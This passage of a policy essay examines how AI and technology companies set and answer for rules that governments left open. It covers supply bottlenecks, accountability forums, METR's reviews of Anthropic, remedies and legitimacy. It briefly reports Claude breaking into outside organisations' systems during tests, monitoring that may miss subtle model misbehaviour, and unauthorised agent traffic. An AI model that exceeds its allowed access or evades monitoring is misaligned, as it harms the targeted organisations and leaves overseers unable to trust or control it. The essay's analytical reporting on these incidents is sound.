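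Drug companies sometimes went to court to enforce their restrictions, with mixed results. In 2018 Alvogen persuaded a judge to stop Nevada from using its midazolam in an execution. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas of obtaining a paralysing drug under false pretences, but the state's supreme court let the executions proceed. Arkansas put four men to death in eight days, before its supply of midazolam expired.

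South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024, largely because it could not get the drugs. The restriction failed after the state passed a secrecy law in 2023 and found a supplier of pentobarbital within months. Nationally, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 but passed 40 in 2025. Court rulings and changes of governor explain part of both the fall and the rise, so the restrictions do not account for the whole fall.

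### Bottlenecks and substitutes

| Case | What public authorities had left open | The company's choice | Who was affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, from 2022 | Which Ukrainian operations a donated service would support | SpaceX refused coverage near Crimea | Ukrainian soldiers and civilians | A US contract followed, but control is still in dispute |
| Contact tracing, 2020 | Which design an app should use | Apple and Google opened their interface only to decentralised apps | Phone users and health services | Germany and the UK accepted the terms; France kept a centralised app |
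| Facial recognition, from 2020 | Federal limits on police use | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft declined to supply US police | People in police searches | Congress passed no law, and police used other suppliers |
| Execution drugs, from 2011 | Whether manufacturers must supply prisons | Manufacturers refused to sell for executions | Prisoners and, potentially, patients | States found secret suppliers and other methods |

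Companies got their way when they controlled a bottleneck, something that others needed and could not get elsewhere. Britain's health service could hire another software firm, but it could not give its citizens another kind of phone. Amazon had no such control in facial recognition. As in the earlier illustration, the outcome depended on how many users could switch.

Hospira was the only American source of thiopental, so its withdrawal almost completely ended the drug's use. But states could execute prisoners by other means, and each later restriction affected only one more drug. In 2024, three large gas suppliers refused to sell nitrogen for executions, though nitrogen makes up most of the air. A company that controls a product can therefore block a use only if no substitute will serve. The developer of the AI model that is best at finding software flaws is in a weaker position than Apple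 was if a slightly worse model can do the same job, or will be able to within a few months.

Governments regained some control in three ways. The Pentagon used a contract, American cities and Ukraine's cabinet made their own rules, and states with the death penalty went around the manufacturers. Rules worked best when they covered a use regardless of who supplied the product, as in Detroit. The contract worked worst. Three years after the Pentagon began paying for satellite service in Ukraine, members of Congress could not find out who was allowed to slow it down. Going around a company was possible but had drawbacks, as with France's app, which seldom warned anyone.

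Four cases cannot establish any of this as a general rule. They are well known because the companies' decisions had large, visible effects, so they leave out restrictions that failed quietly and gaps that a regulator filled within weeks. It is also easy to call something a bottleneck after a company has won. That objection is weaker for Apple and Google, whose control of phone software was obvious before anyone proposed an app. It is stronger for SpaceX, because if the White House ordered the October 2026 limits, the government was using the company's bottleneck rather than losing to the company.

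## Who can make a company answer for its decisions

Members of Congress asked Elon Musk who had slowed Ukraine's Starshield terminals and got no clear answer. Musk could ignore their letters as long as he faced no consequences for doing so. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

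A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a single journalist. The duty to explain can be informal, or the actor can take it on voluntarily. The consequences can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman may have no power to punish but report to a parliament that does. But Bovens argues that if no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information.

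This definition excludes much of what companies call accountability. Publishing test results is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting the public before a decision doesn't count either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, meaning a willingness to act openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism through which someone can call an actor to account. Anthropic, which publishes long reports on its models, may have a good deal of the virtue while few people can call it to account.

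Suppose a developer updates its chatbot to answer more questions about drug doses because nurses have complained about refusals. The company is the one to answer for the change, though a product manager, a testing team and an executive may each have approved part of it. It publishes some test results but doesn't have to tell anyone why it accepted a small increase in dangerous answers in exchange for fewer refusals. California's SB 53 requires disclosures about catastrophic risks, which do not include one patient's overdose. Nurses and reporters can ask questions and form a judgement, but the company can decline to reply. A dissatisfied nurse can cancel her subscription. If a patient dies, the family can sue, and a court can then make the company hand over its records. A company therefore has to answer fully for an ordinary release only if the release causes serious harm and somebody traces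 the harm back to it.

### The forums that exist

| Forum | What it can see | What it can demand | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board or trust | Internal reports, mostly prepared by management | Explanations from executives | A veto, or a new chief executive |
| Investors | Financial filings and company briefings | Accurate statements of major risks, once the company offers shares to the public | A lower share price, votes, lawsuits over false statements |
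| Employees | Their own teams' work | Very little | Resignations and public warnings |
| Customers | The product and its terms | Whatever their contract promises | Lost business |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties bring or obtain | Documents and sworn testimony | Damages, orders and penalties |
| Regulators | Whatever a statute lets them request | Records and answers | Fines and orders, where a statute allows |
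| Outside evaluators | What the company agrees to show | What their agreement provides | A critical report |
| The press | Leaks, public documents and its own tests | Nothing | Bad publicity |

Boards have the strongest formal powers. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy of February 2026 lets senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, among others, veto big advances in capability. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint most of its directors. However, the company can rewrite the policy at any time. A board's decisions can also be hard to sustain. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors wanted him back, and he returned within five days.

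American securities law gives a company good reason to be candid with investors, because they can sue over a misleading filing. In the documents it filed on 26 October for its planned share offering, Anthropic admits that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour by its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. But investors mainly want to know about risks to their money, so harm to outsiders matters to them as investors only if the company ends up paying for it.

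Employees often know about a problem first. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes Robinson's concerns as mostly about ordinary dangers rather than human extinction. SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, so it might not have protected him if he had stayed and complained. He attracted attention by resigning, but gave up his access to the next safety report.

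Customers can push a company toward more caution or less. A boycott helped persuade OpenAI to amend its Pentagon agreement within days. Amodei says that biologists joke about how much Claude's safeguards block, and that competitors use this to win business from Anthropic. Customers who want fewer refusals can switch to a competitor, but people whom a biological weapon might kill have no such leverage if they aren't customers.

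The Amsterdam court that ruled against xAI met every part of Bovens's definition. It heard the company's explanation, rejected it and set a daily penalty for failing to comply. But a court can act only after someone sues, and it can enforce only existing legal duties. Most people in the altered photographs lacked the money and expertise that the charity Offlimits had to bring the case.

A regulator can start an investigation without waiting for a victim. In September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into possible harm to consumers across the AI industry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed this the morning after attending the signing of the White House accord with several of the companies under investigation. Days later Trump appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026)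 fears that the administration will use the threat of enforcement to stop companies from slowing down, as Trump had already threatened to do. A company can answer fully to a body whose priorities differ from the public's. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

The press cannot force a company to answer, but it can draw public attention to a buried disclosure. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Most coverage led with another part of the report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the failure, though no outsider seems to have noticed it while it lasted.

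Sometimes a critic gets only a long reply from a company. Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy campaigner, listed nine ways he thought Anthropic's conduct contradicted its principles, including dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the reply, in which Amodei concedes some mistakes, defends the policy changes as necessary flexibility and lists sacrifices Anthropic made for safety. Amodei explained himself in more detail than many ministers would. Calvin could judge the explanation, but he could impose no consequence except more criticism.

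### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators invited by a company can see far more than reporters can, but the company sets the terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

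The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models had limited abilities and much less because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented a disaster. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them, so someone who read only that version would have had more confidence in the monitoring than the full evidence justified.

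The review is good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning. It cannot show that the internal report was complete, because the reviewers had no other records to compare it with. It also provides no evidence about developers that have never allowed such a review.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment. Anthropic provided internal data between mid-August and late October, and METR also interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but it thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at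 well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

A company that decides whether it has crossed its own threshold has an obvious reason to decide that it hasn't. METR disagreed publicly, but only months after the models existed, and it could not make Anthropic act on the disagreement. METR has some influence over what Anthropic publishes. After reviewing the February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in line with changes the two had discussed.

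The prospect of a review can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

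In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

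A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The right to publish answers part of this criticism, because a company has less influence over the conclusions of a report it cannot veto. But six people still cannot watch the whole company, and Anthropic has not said that any outsider can stop a release.

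### Scores for promises and disclosure

Studies that cover many companies mostly rely on what those companies publish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments of 2023 to assess the public records of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly over 50%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

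A company that scored zero may have excellent security for its weights and say nothing about it, partly because the details would help thieves. A company can also earn points for a web page that does not match its practice. The study is strong evidence that outsiders often could not tell whether companies had kept their promises, and much weaker evidence that companies broke them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures disclosure directly. Its 2025 edition scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they explain where their training data came from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average probably fell partly because the index added harder questions and several companies it had not scored before. A developer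 can earn a point by disclosing a reckless practice, so a high score does not mean its models are safe. Neither study would have been likely to detect that the filters on Anthropic's contractor chats were off.

The chemical industry is a better test of whether promises change conduct. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American chemical trade association created the Responsible Care programme. From 1989 the association required its members to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions each plant reported to the government, weighted the chemicals by how dangerous they were and adjusted for the plant's size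 and industry.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also found that companies with worse pollution records were more likely to join. They concluded that the programme had attracted companies that wanted its reputation without doing the work, because it had no outside checks or explicit penalties.

This result does not prove that Responsible Care made anyone pollute more. Companies that joined differed from the rest in ways that the statistics may not fully account for, and non-members may have copied good practices from members, which would hide some of the benefit. Reducing emissions was also only one of the programme's aims. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participating plants had fewer accidents. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion at its plant, whereas pollution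 mostly harms other people. If the same is true of AI, voluntary rules should work best against failures that would hurt the developer itself.

King and Lenox could do their study only because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies. To find out whether companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fewer serious incidents than other developers, a researcher would have to start with the incidents that companies chose to disclose.

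### The problem of many hands

Even a forum with real powers may not know whom to question. Bovens describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who was responsible. Officials inherit old practices, add their own and often leave before the results appear. With AI, the people involved are also spread across several organisations. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that no organisation controls the whole chain from computing power and the model to the final use.

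Suppose a county welfare office uses AI to look for fraud and wrongly stops a family's payments. The caseworker says the software flagged the family. The software company replies that caseworkers were supposed to check every flag, and that an update to the underlying model had changed the software's results. The model's developer points to its usage policy, which required human oversight, and the cloud provider says it only supplied the computers. All four statements could be true without the family getting its payments back.

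Something similar happened after Claude broke into outside systems. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the open internet, although Claude had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of this mistake and not as evidence that the model had bad aims, but it later walked the letter back, according to thezvi. The partner did make the mistake, but Anthropic had chosen the partner and run the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and it took about seven months to find the earliest incident.

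Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, blame the person at the top, blame every member, or judge each person by what they did. Blaming every member would be absurd for a company with thousands of employees. Blaming the chief executive is simple and gives them a reason to ask questions, though it may punish them for a decision that nobody reported to them. Judging each person separately is fairest but depends on records that outsiders seldom have.

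Courts often treat an organisation as a single actor, which works well when only one company is involved. When there are several, the court still has to decide which of them should answer. The Dutch court held xAI responsible rather than its users because xAI controlled what Grok could do. In the welfare case, the same principle would divide responsibility between the county and the software company. The county should answer for the family's lost income because it could have restored the payments while it checked, and the software company should answer for failing to test the updated model. A contract between them could settle who finally pays, but it should not leave the family to work out which of them was at fault.

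### Remedies and their costs

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public register of important decisions, which a company would fill in before it acts. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An independent supervisor would read the full entries, while the public would see a summary that named the person responsible. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak freely. In the drug-dose example, a reporter could learn that a particular executive had approved the change after a warning, but not who gave the warning.

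They recommend a similar register for AI agents, with a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date for each one. This would help in organisations where an agent keeps running after the employee who set it up has left.

The main weakness of a register is that the company writes it. Staff can record objections after the real decision has been made, or divide a controversial choice into several routine ones. Naming the person responsible can also make them a scapegoat, especially if reviewers look only at how a decision turned out. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge whether the person considered the evidence and answered the warnings, so that a reasonable decision with a bad result would remain defensible. They concede that a register makes someone explain a decision but does not create consequences.

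An independent audit would check the company's account against its own records. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that for this to work like bank supervision, the company must not pay its supervisor directly, and the supervisor must be able to escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They suggest paying the supervisor from a fund that all developers contribute to, and signing a contract that lets it halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. A mistaken order could delay a useful model for months, and the few people qualified to do the work often have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Legal power is also not enough if the supervisor doesn't use it. Switzerland's bank supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, but it never used its strongest powers.

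OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that no government agency would oversee the authority the way the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the brokers' organisation. Without that oversight, the authority could end up much like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in the 1990s.

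Incident reporting would give researchers some of the data that King and Lenox had, but only if companies recognise their incidents. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them would not have shortened that delay. Reporting also makes careful companies look worse, since a developer that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find more problems than one that searches none. Regulators would have to require a minimum amount of searching and penalise concealment much more heavily than an honest report.

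Anthropic reviews its own refusals, so the users it refuses need somewhere outside the company to appeal. One possible model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users of social networks take a dispute over removed content or a closed account to a certified outside body, although the body's decision does not bind the platform. A similar body for AI could see a company's confidential reasons and tell it to reconsider. But attackers could appeal too, and a detailed explanation could show them how to avoid detection. An appeal would also do nothing for a hospital's patients, who never applied for access and may not know that the hospital's software supplier did.

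Liability is the only one of these remedies that pays the person harmed. It also gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to write a rule for every new product. But the injured person has to prove what caused the harm, often against several companies that blame one another. A company worried about lawsuits may also stop its AI from answering a nurse's legitimate question about a dose.

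Liability is weakest for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company can lose at most its own $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A $100 million precaution that removed the risk would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but the company would be spending $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, but insurers would have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened.

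## Whether a company can have the right to set such rules

A company could open its records and pay for every harm its decision caused, and still have had no right to make that decision. Even if OpenAI's new threshold for calling the police caught more attackers and reported fewer harmless people than any rule the Canadian Parliament would have written, someone in Tumbler Ridge could accept that and still ask why a company in San Francisco got to choose it. Similarly, a legislature can have the right to pass a law even when the law is foolish.

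Whether a rule is good is a separate question from whether its maker was entitled to make it. The second question concerns legitimacy, the rightfulness of an authority's claim to make rules for others. Philosophers usually ask whether such a claim is justified, while sociologists ask whether the people subject to it believe that it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) takes the sociological approach. The two approaches can give different answers, because good publicity can persuade people to accept a company's unjustified claim, and a scandal can lead them to reject a justified one.

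### Consent, procedure and results

People can authorise a ruler by agreeing to be ruled. John Locke gave the classic account in 1689, and critics have long pointed out that hardly anyone has agreed to their government. Democracies rely instead on representation, which gives voters on the losing side an equal say and a chance to try again. To have authority on either basis, a company would need the agreement of everyone its rule affects, or of people who represent them, but only its customers agree to its terms of service.

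From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to follow the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, 88% of them against a package of changes that included abolishing the votes. This was less than 0.1% of Facebook's roughly one billion users, so the company adopted the changes anyway.

A second ground for a company's right to set rules is fair procedure, which means announcing rules in advance, hearing the people affected, treating like cases alike, giving reasons and allowing impartial review. Abiri cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when an authority explains itself, listens and seems neutral. A company can do all this without holding an election. Most developers now publish their rules, but few hear from outsiders before adopting them, and companies usually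 review their own refusals of requests.

The third ground is good results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if they would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. For example, most people do better to follow a pharmacist's instructions on doses. A developer would have to show, with evidence it does not control, that people do better under its rule than without it. Raz's test also applies person by person. Anthropic's choice of which software to defend first may have helped one hospital's patients but not another's.

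Many respected institutions, such as central banks, are run by unelected officials who rely mostly on expertise and results. But an elected legislature gave central banks their task and can change it, which gives them a source of authority that a developer filling a policy gap lacks.

### Arguments for company discretion

The simplest defence of a company's restriction is that a company may choose its customers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, accepts that Anthropic has this freedom and that the Pentagon may therefore buy from another company. This freedom justifies a company's decisions about its own participation much better than its decisions about which other people get protection first. The law has also long limited it where customers have nowhere else to go. English common law required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve any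 traveller who could pay, and Apple's position during the pandemic was closer to theirs than to an ordinary shopkeeper's.

A company may sometimes have a duty to refuse, as well as the freedom to. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should avoid contributing to abuses even where a state neglects its obligations. Microsoft arguably had a duty to stop storing the intercepted phone calls, whether or not Israeli law allowed the Israeli military to collect them. This argument is strong where the harm is serious and the company's product helps to cause it. It does not justify using a product as leverage over unrelated conduct, for example by refusing to sell word processors to a government over its tax policy.

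Companies also have technical knowledge and can act quickly. A developer learns what a model can do weeks or months before anyone outside, and no legislature could have passed a law on Mythos between February and April. But although a developer can measure how many nurses a classifier blocks for each poisoner it stops, technical expertise does not determine how many blocked nurses are too many. The biologists at Asilomar faced the same limit. Speed justifies a company making the first decision, but this reason weakens every month that the company keeps sole control of the decision.

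A company's refusal to supply AI may restrain a government that abuses its power. Rozenshtein doubts that it restrains much, because the government can get AI from another company. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, written with Nathan Sanders, adds that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models and could manage without any large technology company. But these writers underrate how refusal made public a set of contract terms that officials and executives had been negotiating in private.

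Rozenshtein also asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine that, under a different president in 2029, xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil-rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be able to drop xAI, and it is hard to defend one company's refusal in principle without defending the other's. Both refusals are tolerable because officials can use other suppliers, so neither restrains a government very much. If officials had no alternative, a company could block a good government's policies as well as a bad one's.

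### Arguments against it

The people who make these decisions at AI companies are not elected. Sam Altman, explaining why OpenAI's safeguards are looser than Anthropic's, said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that no one elected Altman to make that tradeoff. In a May survey of 1,000 American adults, 78% felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026).

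The objection that nobody elected the people making these decisions is too broad if it covers every company decision, since it would also apply to newspaper editors and supermarket managers. It is a serious objection to decisions that work as public rules. Altman's tradeoff seems to be one of these, because the people it harms may never use ChatGPT.

Companies also profit from their rules. Schneier and Sanders argue that the leading models perform so similarly that branding matters a great deal, and that a reputation as the moral supplier may be worth more to Anthropic than the contracts it lost. A selfish motive does not make a rule bad, and politicians have selfish motives too. But politicians who want to be re-elected have to care about the voters a rule burdens, while a company has little reason to protect anyone other than its customers and investors when doing so becomes expensive.

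Letting companies set these rules also concentrates power, because a few executives can change what hundreds of millions of people across many countries may do with a model. Competition limits this power, but it also weakens restrictions. A rule shared by the leading developers would prevent more harm, but people would have fewer ways to avoid it if it were bad. Shared private standards therefore need a stronger claim to legitimacy than one company's policy does.

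The last objection is that companies displace democratic decisions. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, argues in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* that public institutions have already failed when companies have to insist on basic ethical limits. Ramos wants governments to use their purchasing power first and then legislate. This is a criticism of governments more than of companies. If a legislature was never going to act, a company that sets its own rules does not displace a democratic decision, unless it helped keep the legislature from acting.

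It is worse for a company to overrule a decision that legislators have made than to set a rule where they have made none. OpenAI's ban on live facial identification comes close to overruling one, because the EU's AI Act lets police use the technique in a few emergencies. But the Act does not require anyone to supply it, and European police can buy from other companies. Britain's health ministers could not turn to another supplier when Apple and Google decided which contact-tracing apps would work.

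### Restricting and permitting

Most of these arguments are about restrictions, perhaps because refusals are easier to notice than permissions. By ordinary moral standards, a person needs less justification for declining to help a stranger than for exposing one to danger. A company's freedom to choose its customers supports Anthropic's refusal to analyse Americans' records, which left the Pentagon roughly where it would have been without Claude. That freedom is no defence of xAI's decision to let users digitally undress strangers in photographs, because the decision made those strangers worse off.

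On this view, a permission should need more justification than a restriction, but companies have generally had to explain themselves more when they refuse. This is partly for political reasons, since a refused customer knows who refused and is often powerful, while the people harmed by a permission may not yet know it.

The difference shrinks in two situations. The first is when people depend on the product, as Ukrainian soldiers depended on Starlink, because restricting it can leave them in danger. The second is when a company releases a product to only some of the people who want it. Anthropic had to justify both the danger of letting fifty organisations use Mythos and the disadvantage to everyone it left out.

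How much justification a company's decision needs should depend more on how it affects outsiders, and whether anyone can still change the outcome, than on what the decision is called. By this test, an open-weight release of a dangerous model needs the most justification, because it exposes people who never agreed to the risk and nobody can withdraw it. A refusal to sell one of several similar products needs the least.

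### Procedure without authorisation

Companies have responded to doubts about their authority by imitating public institutions. They write rules in legal language, call some of them constitutions, hear appeals and appoint people to act like judges. Abiri accepts that this can make their decisions less arbitrary. A company that publishes a rule and gives reasons finds it harder to treat similar users differently. But in his view, fair procedure can justify how a company uses its power without explaining why it should have that power. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who argued in 2016 that a company's authority does not come from the consent of the people it governs, whatever procedures it adopts.

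Abiri distinguishes thin legality, the outward forms of law such as public, stable and consistently applied rules, from thick legality, in which a political community makes the rules through institutions it recognises. Experiments in China suggest that the outward forms alone make people see a policy as somewhat more legitimate. Respondents did so when a policy had a legal basis, even if the policy was online censorship and the law came with no guarantee of rights or independent courts. Fair treatment, such as giving people a chance to speak, had a larger effect.

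That finding should concern anyone who judges a company by its written policies. If legal form can make censorship more acceptable, it can do the same for a weak safety policy. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which a company publishes rules that do not constrain it and consults people without listening to them.

He proposes that public bodies write the rules a model follows. Legislatures, regulators or professional bodies would adopt a model's constitution in public, give their reasons, and set a procedure for changing it. Randomly selected citizens could help draft the constitution. He would limit this to systems that seriously affect speech, opportunities or legal decisions. Because countries would not all accept a single text, they could add their own provisions to a common base.

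Abiri's argument is in tension with his assumption that legitimacy consists in people's belief. On that assumption, a company would be legitimate if most people accepted its rules, whoever wrote them. His claim that corporate procedure cannot supply authorisation would then be a prediction about what the public will believe, which surveys could refute. The claim is more persuasive if it is about who is actually entitled to rule, which surveys could not settle, because following fair procedures does not by itself give a company authority, just as holding fair trials does not make a private person a judge.

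### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built the most ambitious private imitation of a court. It announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over user data and over hate speech in Myanmar, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members come from many countries and include academics and journalists. They decide whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta has promised to comply. They also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to respond publicly to these recommendations but may reject them. An irrevocable trust funds the Board, so Meta cannot take back money it has already paid if it dislikes a ruling.

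The Oversight Board has changed how Meta treats its users. Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations, by the Board's own count in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. In one case, the Board ruled that an Iranian protest slogan, literally "death to Khamenei", was political rhetoric and not a threat. After Meta allowed it, posts using the slogan rose by 29% across the Instagram accounts the Board measured. Meta also began telling users which rule they had supposedly broken. A small change of wording counts as much as a major reform in the 75% figure, but even Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with real independence and meaningful reforms.

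The limits of the Oversight Board's power became obvious in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's professional fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Users could now, for example, call gay people mentally ill. In April the Board rebuked the company and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board could order Meta to remove a particular post. Unlike a constitutional court, which can strike down a law, it could not restore the old policy, because Meta had kept the power to make the rules.

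Meta also controls the Oversight Board's future funding. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta has cut the budget, may stop paying after 2028 and has been referring fewer cases. An irrevocable trust protects the Board from punishment for past rulings, but its members know that Meta decides whether to add more money to the trust.

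No other platform has set up such a board. A similar one for AI could hear users' appeals, but its members would still owe their positions to a company, and nobody outside that company would have authorised them to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### The public-input experiments of 2023

AI developers have tried asking the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support and rewrote them as a constitution, a list of principles for training a model.

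About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small model on each text. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's text showed less social bias.

The experiment showed that a company could turn public opinion into training instructions without making a worse product. But it gave the participants no power, since Anthropic chose the question, the sample and the method of combining answers, and did not promise to use the result. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

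Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026. Unlike the 2023 version, it does not refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) expresses regret that it does not clearly include rights such as liberty and freedom of religion. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, found the document both heartening and alarming. Her preference for outside oversight is unsurprising, since she sits on Meta's Oversight Board. Still, the Universal Declaration came from governments, and by dropping it Anthropic gave up one of the few public texts that could give its constitution authority.

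In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said the results would not bind it, at least at first. One winning team used a chatbot to ask 500 Americans about the values behind their views on divisive questions, such as how an AI should talk to a girl considering an abortion. The team combined their answers into a map showing which values participants thought wiser, and 89% of participants felt the process had represented them well.

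In January 2024 OpenAI set up a small team to continue the work. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people in several countries. It compared their preferences with its rules for its models and changed some of those rules, but rejected or postponed other suggestions.

Both companies' experiments gave the public more influence than most customers have over a product, and the methods could help a legislature too. But the public's role was only advisory, and the company made the final decision. An advisory referendum has the same weakness, except that voters can remove a government that ignores the result. A developer could get closer to real authorisation if it promised in advance to adopt the result within stated limits and let an independent body choose the question. Even then, 1,000 Americans could hardly authorise a rule for users in other countries, such as India.

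### What surveys found in 2026

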